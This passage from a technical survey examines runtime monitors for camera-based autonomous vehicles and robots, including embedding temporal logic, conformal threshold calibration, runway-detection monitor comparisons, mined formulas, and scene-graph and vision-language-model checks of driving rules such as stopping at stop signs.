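For each image, the monitor computes a CLIP embedding and compares it with the embeddings of captions for the two predicates. A predicate is true if its similarity is above 0.4. In the sequence that Mavridou and colleagues show, the monitor returns "true" from the third image onwards. Given the formula above, this verdict determines most of the predicate values:

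| Image | `on_path` | `cone_encounter` | State afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | waiting | false |
| 2 | yes or no | no | waiting | false |
| 3 | yes or no | yes | settled | true |
| later | no, unless `cone_encounter` is true | yes or no | settled | true |

The verdict "false" at the first two images may only mean that the rover is still on its way. Any run in the waiting state can still satisfy the requirement, so this monitor cannot distinguish a stuck rover from a slow one. It would need a time limit to raise a useful alarm, and the English requirement doesn't give one. The predicate is also looser than the requirement, since an image may resemble a caption about a traffic cone while the rover is still several metres away.

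The example illustrates a workflow but does not evaluate it. Mavridou and colleagues show one short sequence, report no error rates and do not explain why they chose 0.4.

### Measuring what a test set covers

SemaLens would use the same similarity to find gaps in a collection of test images. Engineers list features of the operational design domain, such as fog, night and snow, and an image covers a feature if its similarity to the feature's description exceeds a threshold they choose. Nobody has to label the images. A manufacturer could check 10,000 pictures of stop signs this way and find that only 12 match "snow".

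In another version, engineers train a mapping from the embeddings of the car's own perception network to CLIP's, then measure coverage in terms of what that network represents. The mapping could also help explain the network's outputs. For instance, if the network classifies an image as a truck, engineers can check whether "metallic" and "rectangular" also score highly.

These measurements inherit CLIP's mistakes. If CLIP matches "snow" to white lorries, the test set will appear to cover winter driving, so nobody will collect the missing images. People can reduce this risk by checking a sample of the matches for each feature, which is much less work than labelling every image.

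### Embedding Temporal Logic

Kapoor, Hammer and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrained Embeddings as a Behavior Specification Mechanism*, build a temporal logic on distances between embeddings. One of their examples is a rescue robot that has to find a victim while avoiding fire. If *z* is the embedding of the current image, the requirement becomes:

eventually (dist(*z*, *z*_victim) ≤ ε₁) and always (dist(*z*, *z*_fire) > ε₂)

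The targets *z*_victim and *z*_fire can come from images or text. Other formulas require a robot to visit two places in order, or to reach a viewpoint and stay there. The 2025 paper uses the logic to plan a robot's movements. A learned model predicts the embeddings that would result from various sequences of actions, and the planner picks the sequence whose predicted embeddings best satisfy the formula.

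A year later, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, adapted the logic to monitoring. To define a predicate, an engineer chooses a set of target embeddings, a distance function, a way to combine the distances to several targets, a comparison such as "at most", and a threshold ε. The usual choice is the distance to the nearest target:

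δ(*z*) = the smallest distance between *z* and any target

The predicate holds if δ(*z*) ≤ ε. "Not", "and", "until", "eventually" and "always" then work as they do in ordinary temporal logic.

The logic also gives each formula a robustness, a number that measures the margin by which a trace satisfies the formula and is negative if the trace violates it. For a predicate of this form, the robustness is ε − δ(*z*). "Not" reverses the sign, and "and" takes the smaller of two values. "Always" takes the smallest value over all time steps, and "eventually" takes the largest.

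In Kapoor and colleagues' worked example, the targets are images of a robot gripper that is not holding an object. The formula requires this to always be true, and the threshold is 0.409.

| Time step | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest target | 0.327 | 0.374 | 0.403 | 0.427 |
| Robustness of the predicate | 0.082 | 0.035 | 0.006 | −0.018 |

(The paper prints −0.019 for the last value, presumably because it rounds later.) The smallest value is negative, so the trace violates the formula. The monitor raises its alarm at step 15, when the gripper has grasped the object. If the formula had used "eventually" instead of "always", its robustness would be 0.082 and the trace would satisfy it.

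If a requirement is about a measured distance, its robustness is in metres, and an engineer can judge whether a margin of 0.006 matters. Embedding distances have no physical unit, so the margin at step 14 could be trivial or ample.

For the stop-sign requirement, an embedding predicate can replace `sign` but not `decelerate`, because a single image doesn't show whether a car is slowing down. The speed sensor should supply `decelerate` instead. Embedding Temporal Logic as defined has only embedding predicates, but ordinary ones would be easy to add, since both kinds are true or false at each time step.

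### Two ways to choose the threshold

The threshold has to come from recorded runs in which a person or a simulator has marked the frames that really satisfy the predicate. Kapoor and colleagues choose it in two ways. One aims for a balance between recall, the share of true cases that the predicate detects, and precision, the share of its detections that are right. The F1 score combines the two:

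F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of correct detections, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. A program tries each distance in the data as the threshold and keeps the one that gives the highest F1. F1 gives a missed stop sign the same weight as a false alarm.

The alternative is conformal calibration, which limits how often the predicate misses something:

1. For each of *n* calibration runs, find the frames that truly satisfy the predicate and record the largest distance among them. This is the run's score. Any lower threshold would miss at least one frame in that run.
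2. Choose an acceptable error rate α and compute *k* = (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up.
3. Sort the scores and use the *k*-th smallest as the threshold.

Suppose engineers have recorded nine approaches to stop signs, with scores of 0.28, 0.30, 0.31, 0.33, 0.34, 0.36, 0.37, 0.41 and 0.52. If α is 0.2, then *k* = 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the threshold is the eighth score, 0.41. The predicate then has at least an 80% probability of detecting the sign in every relevant frame of a new approach.

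This holds because, if the new approach is statistically like the other nine, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. In eight of those ten cases, it is no higher than the eighth-smallest of the original scores. The argument requires no assumption about how the encoder works or how the distances are distributed, but the new run must be exchangeable with the calibration runs. That condition fails if the calibration runs took place in summer and the car is now driving in snow. For α = 0.1, the method also requires at least nine calibration runs, because with fewer, *k* is larger than *n* and there is no threshold.

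The guarantee covers misses but not false detections. A threshold so high that every image counts as a stop sign would satisfy it. The guarantee is suitable for hazards and triggers, where a miss is the dangerous error. For a predicate such as "the robot has put the load down safely", the dangerous error is a false detection, so engineers would need to bound that instead.

The guarantee also applies to one predicate at a time. If a formula uses two predicates and each has α = 0.1, the probability that neither misses anything may be as low as 80%. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) avoids this loss by training a network to predict the robustness of each basic statement from the images, then computing the robustness of the whole formula from those predictions. Minimum and maximum operations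 never enlarge an error, so if every prediction is within some margin of the true value, the result for any formula built from them is too. One conformal calibration therefore covers a family of formulas. However, engineers must train the network on the quantities of interest, which embedding predicates were meant to avoid.

### Experiments with a simulated car and robot arms

Kapoor and colleagues first tested their monitors on 100 simulated runs of a simple car that moves at one metre per second on a flat square. The simulator tracks the car's position, which can be used to check every verdict. The encoder came from a model designed for a very similar task.

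The predicate for reaching a goal had an F1 of 0.85 and agreed with the simulator on 98.6% of frames. The agreement figure makes the method look better than it is, because the car is seldom at the goal. Based on the paper's numbers, a predicate that was always false would have agreed on about 95% of frames. The predicate for entering a danger zone had an F1 of 0.80, and 31% of the frames it flagged were false alarms. On a formula that required the car to visit two goals in order, the monitor was right in every test run.

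Conformal calibration with α = 0.1 raised recall for the goal from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79. But it isn't always the more cautious choice. In a simulated pick-and-place task, recall for grasping an object was 0.999 with the F1 threshold and 0.883 with the conformal one. The conformal threshold is set to meet an error rate the engineer chooses, and the F1 threshold happened to produce a lower error rate than that. An engineer mainly concerned about misses can use the larger of the two thresholds, since raising a threshold never adds misses.

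Kapoor and colleagues also compared their method with two others on simulated robot arms. Both alternatives learn what embeddings look like in successful runs and flag anything unusual. The table gives F1 scores:

| Task | Embedding Temporal Logic | logpZO | PCA-kmeans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 0.897 | 0.844 | 0.852 |
| Sorting blocks | 0.593 | 0.534 | 0.585 |
| Pick and place | 0.961 | 0.992 | 0.815 |
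| Mean | 0.817 | 0.790 | 0.751 |

The lead over logpZO is small and disappears with conformal thresholds, which gave a mean of 0.789. All three methods did poorly at sorting.

### Real robots

The evidence from real robots is limited. The main test used five episodes from DROID, a large collection of recordings of robot arms, and each episode had two to four phases. Embedding Temporal Logic achieved a mean F1 of 0.813, compared with 0.390 for Qwen2-VL-2B, a vision-language model that was given a frame and a description of each phase and judged whether the robot had completed the task. Embedding Temporal Logic got the order of the phases right in four of the five episodes, compared with two for Qwen2-VL-2B. Four successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate of about 28% to 99%.

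The baseline is a small model from 2024 with two billion parameters, far behind current ones, although Kapoor and colleagues call it state of the art. By March 2026, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues were using its successor, Qwen3-VL, with up to 32 billion parameters, to judge yes-or-no questions about images (*When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, 2026). Even the small model beat the embedding monitor on the one episode with four phases, by 0.585 to 0.531. The comparison therefore leaves open whether embedding distances are more accurate than a good vision-language model, although computing them many times a second should take much less processing power.

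The encoder also had the advantage of coming from a video model trained on DROID itself. Kapoor and colleagues report that it separated the robot's states better than DINOv2, a general-purpose encoder. A car maker might likewise need an encoder trained on its own driving footage, which would make using a pretrained model less appealing.

Another test used 25 DROID episodes in which the robot grasps an object and then releases it, ten for calibration and 15 for evaluation. The predicate for holding an object had an F1 of 0.666, and the one for releasing it had an F1 of 0.258, with a recall of 1.000, a precision of 0.162 and an agreement of 0.163. Numbers like these arise when a predicate is true of almost every frame. The paper reports that the monitor found the correct order, holding and then releasing, in all the episodes. This means little, because if "release" is nearly always true, almost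 any episode in which the robot holds something will pass.

Kapoor and colleagues explain that an open gripper looks much the same before a grasp as after a release. A better image encoder wouldn't solve this, because the difference is in what happened earlier. An engineer could include that history in the formula by defining a predicate `open` for the gripper and writing "eventually (`hold` and eventually `open`)", so that an open gripper counts as a release only if it follows a grasp.

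### Does distance track the intended concept?

Kapoor and colleagues define a monitor as semantically correct if its verdict matches the true state of the world at every step of every run. This depends on whether the encoder puts images that satisfy the predicate on one side of the threshold and all other images on the other. The logic does not ensure this separation.

*SpaceVLM* (2025) gives some reason to think that requirements can be written in terms of a pretrained model's representations. In CLIP's embedding space, images of the same kind of object form compact clusters, and where the clusters are far enough apart, a single similarity threshold can separate one concept from the rest. But the evidence comes from CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures that each show one main object.

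A stop sign is a small part of a road scene. Suppose a camera has a 60-degree field of view and the encoder works with images 224 pixels wide. At a distance of 40 metres, the image spans about 46 metres, so a sign 75 centimetres across is less than four pixels wide. The embedding of the whole image will mostly reflect the road, the trees and the sky. Cropping the image around the sign would help, but the car would first have to find the sign.

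Reference photographs have a related problem, because distance depends on everything in the picture. Kapoor and colleagues' 2025 paper compares eight views of a furnished room using four distance functions. Views of the fireplace form one cluster and views of the dining area another, and even small shifts in viewpoint increase the distance. This sensitivity is useful for a robot that has to return to a particular place, but for a car it means that the image closest to a photograph of a stop sign may be the same junction with the sign removed.

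### Negation and spatial relations

Negation is easy to handle in the formula, where "not `sign`" is true exactly when `sign` is false. It is harder when an engineer writes the negation into a caption, such as "a road with no stop sign". *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) tested whether CLIP-type models could choose the correct description of an image from four. The best result on everyday photographs was 39%, compared with 25% for guessing. On another set of photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct answer stated what was present, and 3% when it stated what was absent. Models with seven times as many parameters did no better.

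Sammani and colleagues found that CLIP's text encoder retains some information about negation. A simple classifier applied to an intermediate layer of the encoder could tell ordinary captions from negated ones with at least 99% accuracy. They then shifted the encoder's internal values in the direction associated with negation. On 900 simple searches, such as one for a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier, this raised the share of correct top results from 44.9% to 54.3%, which is still far too unreliable for a safety monitor. Retraining also gives limited gains. The method in *HANCLIP* (2026) raised the best model's rate of matching an image to the right negated caption at the first attempt from 63.0% to 64.3%.

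Keeping "not" outside the caption doesn't solve every case. An engineer could write the predicate "a cyclist without a light" as "`cyclist` and not `light`", but if the image contains two cyclists and only one has a light, both `cyclist` and `light` are true and the monitor misses the other cyclist. An embedding of a whole image has no separate entries for individual objects, whereas the logics over a detector's output can refer to each object separately.

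CLIP also handles spatial relations badly. *ReCLIP* (2022) tested it on synthetic scenes in which one object was to the left of, to the right of, in front of or behind another, and found that its scores depended little on the arrangement. A monitor for the stop-sign requirement would have to distinguish a sign that faces the car from one that faces a side road. Mavridou and colleagues acknowledge that vision-language models still perform poorly on complex spatial relations.

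Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that more training cannot fix this. They offer a proof that if a CLIP-type embedding space represents the basic contents of images, it cannot also correctly represent which attribute belongs to which object, where objects are, or negation. The proof begins by showing that the best embedding for an image of two objects is a scaled sum of the embeddings for each object alone. A sum is the same in either order, which makes it hard to record which object is on the left.

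The proof may establish less than this. Kang and colleagues find the "best" embedding by maximising its similarity to the right objects and minimising its similarity to all others. But their basic condition requires only that the right objects score higher than the wrong ones, which leaves room for small deviations that might encode the arrangement. An earlier impossibility proof, in *On the Potential of CLIP for Compositional Logical Reasoning* (2023), uses an even stricter condition, which requires a similarity of exactly 1 for every true description and exactly −1 for every negated one. A monitor only needs scores that fall on the right side of a threshold, so the measured failures are better evidence than the proofs against using CLIP for such predicates.

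As a remedy, Kang and colleagues keep the similarity between each word of the caption and each patch of the image, and train a small network to score the grid of similarities. This improved results on several benchmarks, but it adds another learned component to the predicate.

### Who checks the reference images?

In Embedding Temporal Logic, the reference images are part of the specification. Anyone can look at them, whereas the meaning of a specification network is encoded in its weights. But a reviewer can't tell from a photograph which of its features matter. If all the reference images for `sign` show suburban junctions in sunshine, a reviewer will assume the predicate is about stop signs, but the embedding distance may depend just as much on the houses and the light. Kapoor and colleagues list the difficulty of interpreting such predicates in human terms as one of the method's main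 limitations.

A reviewer therefore has to check the predicate's outputs as well as its targets. One way is to label a new set of driving images, including signs in snow, signs behind branches and junctions without signs, and count the errors of each kind. Images just inside and just outside the threshold are especially worth checking because they show where the predicate's boundary lies.

When the predicate uses the nearest target, adding an image to the reference set can make the predicate true in more situations but never in fewer. If someone mistakenly adds a photograph of a red advertisement to the targets for `sign`, the car will get more false alarms. The same kind of mistake in the targets for "load secured" could make the monitor accept a loose load.

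### What happens when the encoder is replaced

If engineers replace the encoder, the formula's meaning changes even if its text stays the same. A distance of 0.409 in one embedding space has no equivalent in another, and images that were close together may now be far apart. The conformal guarantee also no longer applies, because it holds only for distances computed by the encoder used in calibration.

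Restoring it takes less work than starting again if the engineers kept the original images and labels. They can pass the reference images and calibration runs through the new encoder and compute a new threshold the same way. If they stored only the embeddings to save space, they have to record and label new runs.

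## How well do learned monitors detect violations during operation?

Embedding Temporal Logic checks the requirement itself. Many other learned monitors check something easier to measure, such as whether the camera image looks unusual, and treat it as a warning sign. The best monitors in recent experiments caught between 77% and 96% of violations, all in simulators or on recorded video, while the weakest did little better than a random alarm.

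### What a monitor can check

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort monitors by whether they check the operating conditions, the input to a learned component, or the component's own behaviour. A monitor can also check the requirement itself. For the stop-sign requirement, the four would look like this:

| What the monitor checks | Name in the literature | Example of an alarm |
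|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | operational design domain monitoring | the rain sensor reports a downpour, and engineers designed the system for dry weather |
| Input | out-of-distribution monitoring | the image is darker than almost any training image |
| Component's behaviour | out-of-model-scope monitoring | the detector reports a sign in one frame and loses it in the next |
| Requirement | runtime verification | a sign is in view and the car is not decelerating |

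Engineers can usually write the check on operating conditions by hand, as a list of permitted ranges, and verify it like any other program. When the input is a camera image, the other checks generally need a trained model or statistics from training data.

Some monitors check whether a component's outputs agree with each other. For example, some driving models plan a path and also describe their next manoeuvre in words, and *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes monitors that test whether the path matches the description. Such a monitor could catch a model that says it will stop but plans to drive on. However, if the model fails to notice a stop sign, its description and path will still match, and the monitor will not detect the violation.

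### Unusual images and violations

An unusual input is neither sufficient nor necessary for a violation. If an elephant stands next to a stop sign and the car brakes correctly, the image is very unusual but the car has met the requirement. At an ordinary junction on a sunny day, the detector may still miss a clean, visible sign, or the brakes may fail. The car then violates the requirement although the image looks like thousands of training images. Dario and colleagues likewise note that learned components in general often handle unfamiliar inputs correctly and sometimes fail on familiar ones.

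A detector can give a wrong output without the system violating a requirement. *SAVANT* (Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues, 2025) mentions a real failure in which a system mistook a stop sign on a billboard for an actual sign. Braking for the billboard doesn't violate a requirement that only specifies when the car must slow down.

### A comparison on runway detection

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. They trained the network, a small version of the object detector YOLOv5, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway, reported one in the wrong place, or drew a box that overlapped too little with the correct one.

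The monitors worked as follows:

- The operating-conditions monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against a cone-shaped approach region. For example, the aircraft had to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and roll by no more than 10 degrees.
- The input monitor measured four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges. It rejected the image if any of them was extreme compared with the training images.
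- The component monitor used the values in the detector's last layer before the output. During training, it grouped the values that came with correct detections and drew a box around each group. It rejected a new detection whose values fell outside the boxes.

The component monitor examines the values behind each detection, so it would have nothing to examine for a stop sign that the detector missed.

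Dario and colleagues report three measures, each as a share of all test images. The safety gain is the share on which the detector is wrong and the monitor rejects the image. The residual hazard is the share on which the detector is wrong and the monitor accepts the image. The availability cost is the share on which the detector is right and the monitor rejects the image. The last column below divides the availability cost by the safety gain.

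| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Needless rejections per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 3.5 |
| Input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 3.7 |
| Component | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 1.7 |
| Operating conditions and component | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 2.7 |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 3.2 |

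Together, the three monitors caught nearly half of the errors but rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting 41% of the images at random would have caught 41% of the errors. Random rejection makes about four needless rejections per error caught, and the input monitor made 3.7, so it was barely better than chance on this test. The detector was wrong on 17.7% of the images that all three monitors accepted, compared with 20.2% without any monitor.

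The operating-conditions monitor's poor result here is partly artificial. The detector failed on 22% of the images outside the approach cone and 20% of those inside it, so rejecting the outside images removed few errors. Engineers might still want the aircraft to stay inside the cone, because they designed and trained the system to work there.

Dario and colleagues also corrupted the test images with brightness changes, blur, fog and noise, at three strengths each. The input monitor did much better on some of these corruptions. Under the strongest noise, the detector failed on 81.6% of images, and the monitor rejected every image. Under the weakest noise, the monitor still rejected nearly every image, although the detector was right on 68% of them. Under medium-strength frosted-glass blur, the detector failed on 38.6% of images, and the monitor caught fewer of these failures than random rejection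 at the same rate would have.

Dario and colleagues conclude that availability with their monitors is too low for safety-critical use. They chose simple monitors to illustrate their framework, and monitors given a richer description of the image than four summary properties would probably do better.

### Why accuracy is a poor measure

A monitor's accuracy is the share of cases in which it makes the right decision. On the clean runway images, the component monitor was right 77.2% of the time and the three monitors together 58.4%. The detector itself was right 79.8% of the time, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would have been right equally often, and choosing by accuracy alone would mean installing no monitor.

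Accuracy gives a missed error the same weight as a needless rejection. During a landing, a missed error could lead to a crash, while a needless rejection may force the pilot to make a second approach. All the monitors in the table are worth having if engineers consider a missed error ten times as bad as a needless rejection, but only the component monitor is if they consider it twice as bad. If evaluations report hazards removed separately from availability lost, engineers can apply their own weights.

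Accuracy at spotting unusual images can be even more misleading. In the test with weak noise, every image was corrupted, so a monitor that rejected them all would get a perfect score for detecting corruption, even though it would have shut down a detector that still worked most of the time.

The harm a rejection causes also depends on what the system does next, such as switching to a simpler controller. Brief, frequent switches could themselves be dangerous if the car brakes each time.

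### Learning when a component can be trusted

A simulator records values that a system in operation can't measure, such as the true distance to an obstacle. Engineers can use these values to label runs as safe or unsafe, then train a monitor to predict the labels from data available in operation.

*Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) did this for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that helps an aircraft taxi along a runway. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline, and a controller steers accordingly. The requirement was that the aircraft get within 2.5 metres of the centreline in ten seconds and stay there.

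Torfah and colleagues ran 500 simulations and labelled each moment safe if the requirement held in at least eight of ten later time steps. Those ten steps began after a gap of five, which left time for a reaction. They used the labels to train a decision tree, which classifies each moment by applying a series of simple tests to the data. They weighted the errors so that the tree would miss fewer dangerous situations, even though it would raise more false alarms.

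The first tree used the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position. It raised alarms mainly between noon and 6 pm in clear weather, when the aircraft's own shadow caused TaxiNet to make errors. It raised far fewer alarms under heavy cloud, when there was no shadow. An earlier project had found the same weakness by hand and removed it by retraining TaxiNet on images from those hours.

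Even with this monitor, the aircraft often left the runway near the 1,000-foot markers, because skid marks there covered the centreline. Torfah and colleagues trained another tree that also used data on skid marks over the last ten time steps. In the run they show, its alarm handed control to a simulated human, who steered back to the centre. They report no detection rates, so the experiment shows that a monitor can learn meaningful conditions but not how reliably it catches failures.

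They suggest keeping the camera images out of such a monitor because TaxiNet misreads them. This is good advice, but a real aircraft would need a source of data about skid marks. A runway map could supply the data but would be out of date once a hard landing left new marks, and a camera would make the monitor depend on images again.

The same method could show that a car's detector often misses stop signs when the sun is low and straight ahead. The resulting monitor would raise an alarm whenever the car drove into a low sun, whether or not there was a sign.

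### Mining a formula that predicts a violation

A decision tree can become too large to read. In *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring*, Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues (2025) found that an earlier method produced trees with 30 to 200 nodes. Their own method uses specification mining, which infers formulas from recorded runs, to find short formulas in signal temporal logic.

In one of their two simulated tests, a car follows a black car by camera, and dark objects beside the road can mislead it. The requirement is that the true distance between the cars stays between 5 and 15 metres. The other test has a car that must change lanes before it hits a traffic cone. The method works like this:

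1. Simulate 2,000 runs. For each, record the true distances and also what the car can observe, such as the number of black pixels in its camera image. Label the run safe if the true distances meet the requirement.
2. Delete the last 100 time steps from the observable record, so that the formula has to predict the outcome.
3. Pick a random formula with blanks for its numbers, using only operators and measurements that an engineer has allowed. It may contain at most seven operators and predicates. Fill in the numbers that give the lowest cost on a batch of 200 runs.
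4. Replace a random part of the formula with a new random part and fill in the numbers again. If the cost falls, keep the change. If the cost rises by *c*, keep the change with probability exp(−*c*/*T*).
5. Repeat step 4 while gradually lowering *T*. Bad changes are common early on, which helps the search to escape dead ends, and rare later.
6. Stop when the cost is at most 0.05 or after 50 attempts, and keep the best formula found.
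7. Do all this for ten batches to get ten formulas. For a new run, add up their robustness, the margin by which the run satisfies each formula. If the total is negative, raise an alarm.

The cost in steps 3 to 6 has one part for false alarms and one for missed violations. Each part is

*r* + *m*/2 + (2 if *r* > 0.7).

For false alarms, *r* is the share of safe runs that the formula wrongly rejects, and *m* is the average size of the robustness on those runs, scaled between 0 and 1. For missed violations, *r* is the share of unsafe runs that the formula wrongly accepts, and *m* is the same average over those runs.

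In a batch of 170 safe and 30 unsafe runs, for example, a formula that accepts everything misclassifies only 15% of the runs, but it misses all 30 violations, so its loss is at least 1 + 2 = 3. A formula that rejects 34 safe runs and misses three violations misclassifies more runs, 18.5%, but its loss is at most 0.2 + 0.1 + 1 = 1.3, so the search ranks it higher.

Nesterini and colleagues tested the result on 400 new runs for each task and compared it with three existing methods:

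| Method | Car-following: accuracy | Car-following: violations caught | Cones: accuracy | Cones: violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten mined formulas | 95% | 77% | 93% | 96% |
| Ensemble of decision trees | 83% | 0% | 94% | 4% |
| Temporal-logic decision trees | 83% | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| Enumeration of formulas | 80% | 3% | 94% | 4% |

In the cone test, the mined formulas had the lowest accuracy but were the only useful monitor. This is probably largely because their cost function penalises missed violations, while the other methods, as Nesterini and colleagues explain, minimise the overall share of misclassified runs. Those methods might do much better with a similar penalty. Mining also took longer, about 16 hours for the car-following task, although checking the finished formulas is fast.

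One of the mined formulas for the car-following task is:

eventually, at step 321 or later, always (`black_pixels` < 37.6)

For any finite record that lasts until step 321, whether the formula is true depends only on the last image, even though the formula appears to describe how the run develops. If the last image has fewer than 38 black pixels, "always" holds from that step onwards and the formula is true. Otherwise, no stretch that reaches the end can satisfy "always", so the formula is false.

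In the experiment, the formulas gave one verdict per run, exactly 100 steps before its end, and raised false alarms on only about three of the 331 safe car-following runs. In a moving car, the end of the run isn't known in advance, so the monitor has to give a verdict at every step, and each verdict is another chance for a false alarm. The experiment doesn't measure how many false alarms a driver would get over a whole car-following run, which lasted 1,748 steps on average.

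A monitor is also limited by what its sensors record, whatever mining method is used. If a branch hides a stop sign completely, the camera may record the same image as at a junction without a sign. A monitor that uses only the camera must give the same verdict in both places, so it will be wrong in one of them.

### Why a mined formula is not a requirement

The limit of 38 black pixels works because the leading car in the simulation is black and so are some of the objects that mislead the follower. The formula describes what distinguished safe runs from unsafe ones in one simulator, so it might no longer predict anything if the leading car were white, even though the requirement to keep a distance of 5 to 15 metres would stay the same.

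Nesterini and colleagues could tell safe runs from unsafe ones only because people had already written a requirement about the true distance. A formula mined from recordings that aren't labeled safe or unsafe describes what the recorded drivers did. If most of them rolled through stop signs at 10 km/h, a formula that fits the data well might be "always (`at_stop_line` → speed < 15 km/h)". A car can satisfy this formula and still break the law by not stopping. People can use such a formula as a suggested requirement, but somebody has to decide whether it states what cars ought to do.

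### Checking driving rules with scene graphs

A monitor can check a driving rule directly, instead of relying on indirect warnings, if it has a description of the scene. *Specifying and Monitoring Safe Driving Properties with Scene Graphs* (Toledo, Woodlief and colleagues, 2023) uses a scene graph for this. The graph's nodes are objects such as cars, lanes and signs, and its links are relations such as "is in", "controls" or "within 10 metres". The predicate `sign` can then mean that the graph contains a stop sign that controls the car's lane and is within 10 metres of the car. If the graph is correct, this excludes a sign that faces a side road. At each step, the monitor evaluates such predicates and passes the results to an automaton that checks the temporal formula.

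Toledo reports in *SD4AS* (2025) that this approach can express 76% of the rules in Virginia's driving code. Many of the remaining rules require the monitor to track a particular object over time. To detect that a car is following another vehicle too closely, for example, the monitor must check that the car stays too close to the same vehicle, rather than to a van and then, after a lane change, to a different car. In *Scene Flow Specifications* (2025), Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues add variables that keep referring to the same object, which raises the total to 110 of 114 rules, or 96%.

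Researchers monitored three experimental driving systems in the CARLA simulator and found 34 failures to yield at intersections in 30 test runs. What counts as a violation depends on how they encoded the rules. In another test, a car had stopped several metres behind the line, so the formula did not count it as having arrived and recorded a violation when the car took its turn.

When the rules ran in parallel, the monitor finished 99.63% of frames within half a second, but the slowest frame took 13.46 seconds because the work grows with the number of objects in the scene. These times exclude building the scene graph, which came from the simulator, so the experiments show that a monitor can find violations when it has a perfect description of the scene. *Abstract Scene Graphs* (2025) represents both the spatial rules and the current scene as graphs and compares them, but its comparison method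 needs further work before it can run in a vehicle.

### Asking a vision-language model about the scene

On a real road, the description of the car's surroundings has to come from sensors. In *Monitoring Safety Properties for Autonomous Driving Systems with Vision-Language Models*, Toledo, Elbaum and colleagues obtained it by asking a model about camera images. They checked three rules of the same form. One requires the car to be braking if, for two consecutive time steps, something has been within 25 metres and the car's speed has been at least 25 mph. The car supplies its speed and braking data, so the model only has to report the direction and distance range of vehicles, people and bicycles.

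They fine-tuned LLaVA 1.5, an older open model, on most of a new dataset of 209,590 labelled driving scenes. The table gives F1 scores for describing the scene:

| How they asked | LLaVA 1.5 | LLaVA 1.5, fine-tuned | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| List everything in the image | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Describe the object in the box | 0.42 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
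| Yes-or-no questions about the object in the box | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.61 |

The boxes came from human-checked labels, so a car would need another detector to draw them, and the answers would omit any objects that detector missed. GPT-4 Turbo is several generations old, so its scores are weak evidence of what current general models can do without fine-tuning.

With the fine-tuned model, the monitors found 27 of the 34 violations in 199 recordings from Waymo cars and raised four false alarms. In one miss, the model put a car about 40 metres away in the next distance range. In most of the nearly 600 checks, the car was driving too slowly for the rule to apply. It was driving fast enough in only 27 of the checks without a violation, and four of those (about 15%) produced false alarms.

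The monitors did not cover stop signs, and they were probably too slow for the road. The paper lists a processing time of 4.81, without a unit, for the yes-or-no questions without boxes. If this means seconds per image, a car at 50 km/h would travel 67 metres before the answer arrived. Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, cut the delay to about half a second, or 7 metres at the same speed, with a compressed version of Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason1-7B, which looks for hazards that depend on context.

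A monitor that uses a vision-language model (VLM) may answer quickly but make little use of the image. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) tested six open models on driving questions with and without the image. Without it, the models often still made confident decisions based on what usually happens in such situations. They also reacted little when the weather in the scene changed. Most traffic questions have a usual answer, so a model can score well by giving it. Because a monitor has to catch unusual cases, its developers should check that its verdict changes when they remove a relevant object, such as a stop sign, from the image.

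### A monitor for the stop-sign rule

*Correcting Autonomous Vehicle Behavior to Ensure Rule Compliance*, a 2026 conference paper by Toledo, Woodlief and colleagues, instead builds the scene graph with UniAD, a driving network that locates objects and lanes from several cameras at once. One of its rules, which is close to the stop-sign requirement, says that the car must brake fully if it is moving and a stop sign that applies to it is within 10 metres. When the system detects a violation, it corrects the car's commands. In CARLA, it reduced violations by three driving systems, and it could reduce them further with a more accurate scene graph.

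UniAD is not optimised for real-time use. Preliminary tests showed some benefit even with one check per second, but a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres between checks, so it could enter the 10-metre zone and pass the sign without the monitor evaluating the rule there. Below 36 km/h, at least one check would fall inside the zone.

Another of their rules requires a car that has stopped at the sign to accelerate if its lane is clear for 7 metres. Read literally, this conflicts with the rule that a moving car within 10 metres of a stop sign must brake fully. As soon as the car moves off, it must brake again, unless the scene graph drops the sign once the car has stopped. The rule for moving off also omits crossing traffic. Toledo and colleagues acknowledge that the system prioritises the stated rules over unwritten ones.

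## What evidence do certification processes demand?

Researchers usually report how often a detector or monitor is right. Aviation authorities also want to know where each requirement came from, which code implements it, which tests cover it and how bad a failure would be. Their software rules assume that people write programs from requirements, but a network trained on pictures of stop signs isn't written that way. A committee has been working on aviation standards for machine learning since 2019. Its main standard was due in June 2026 but is still a draft, and the first version will exclude components whose failure could kill someone.

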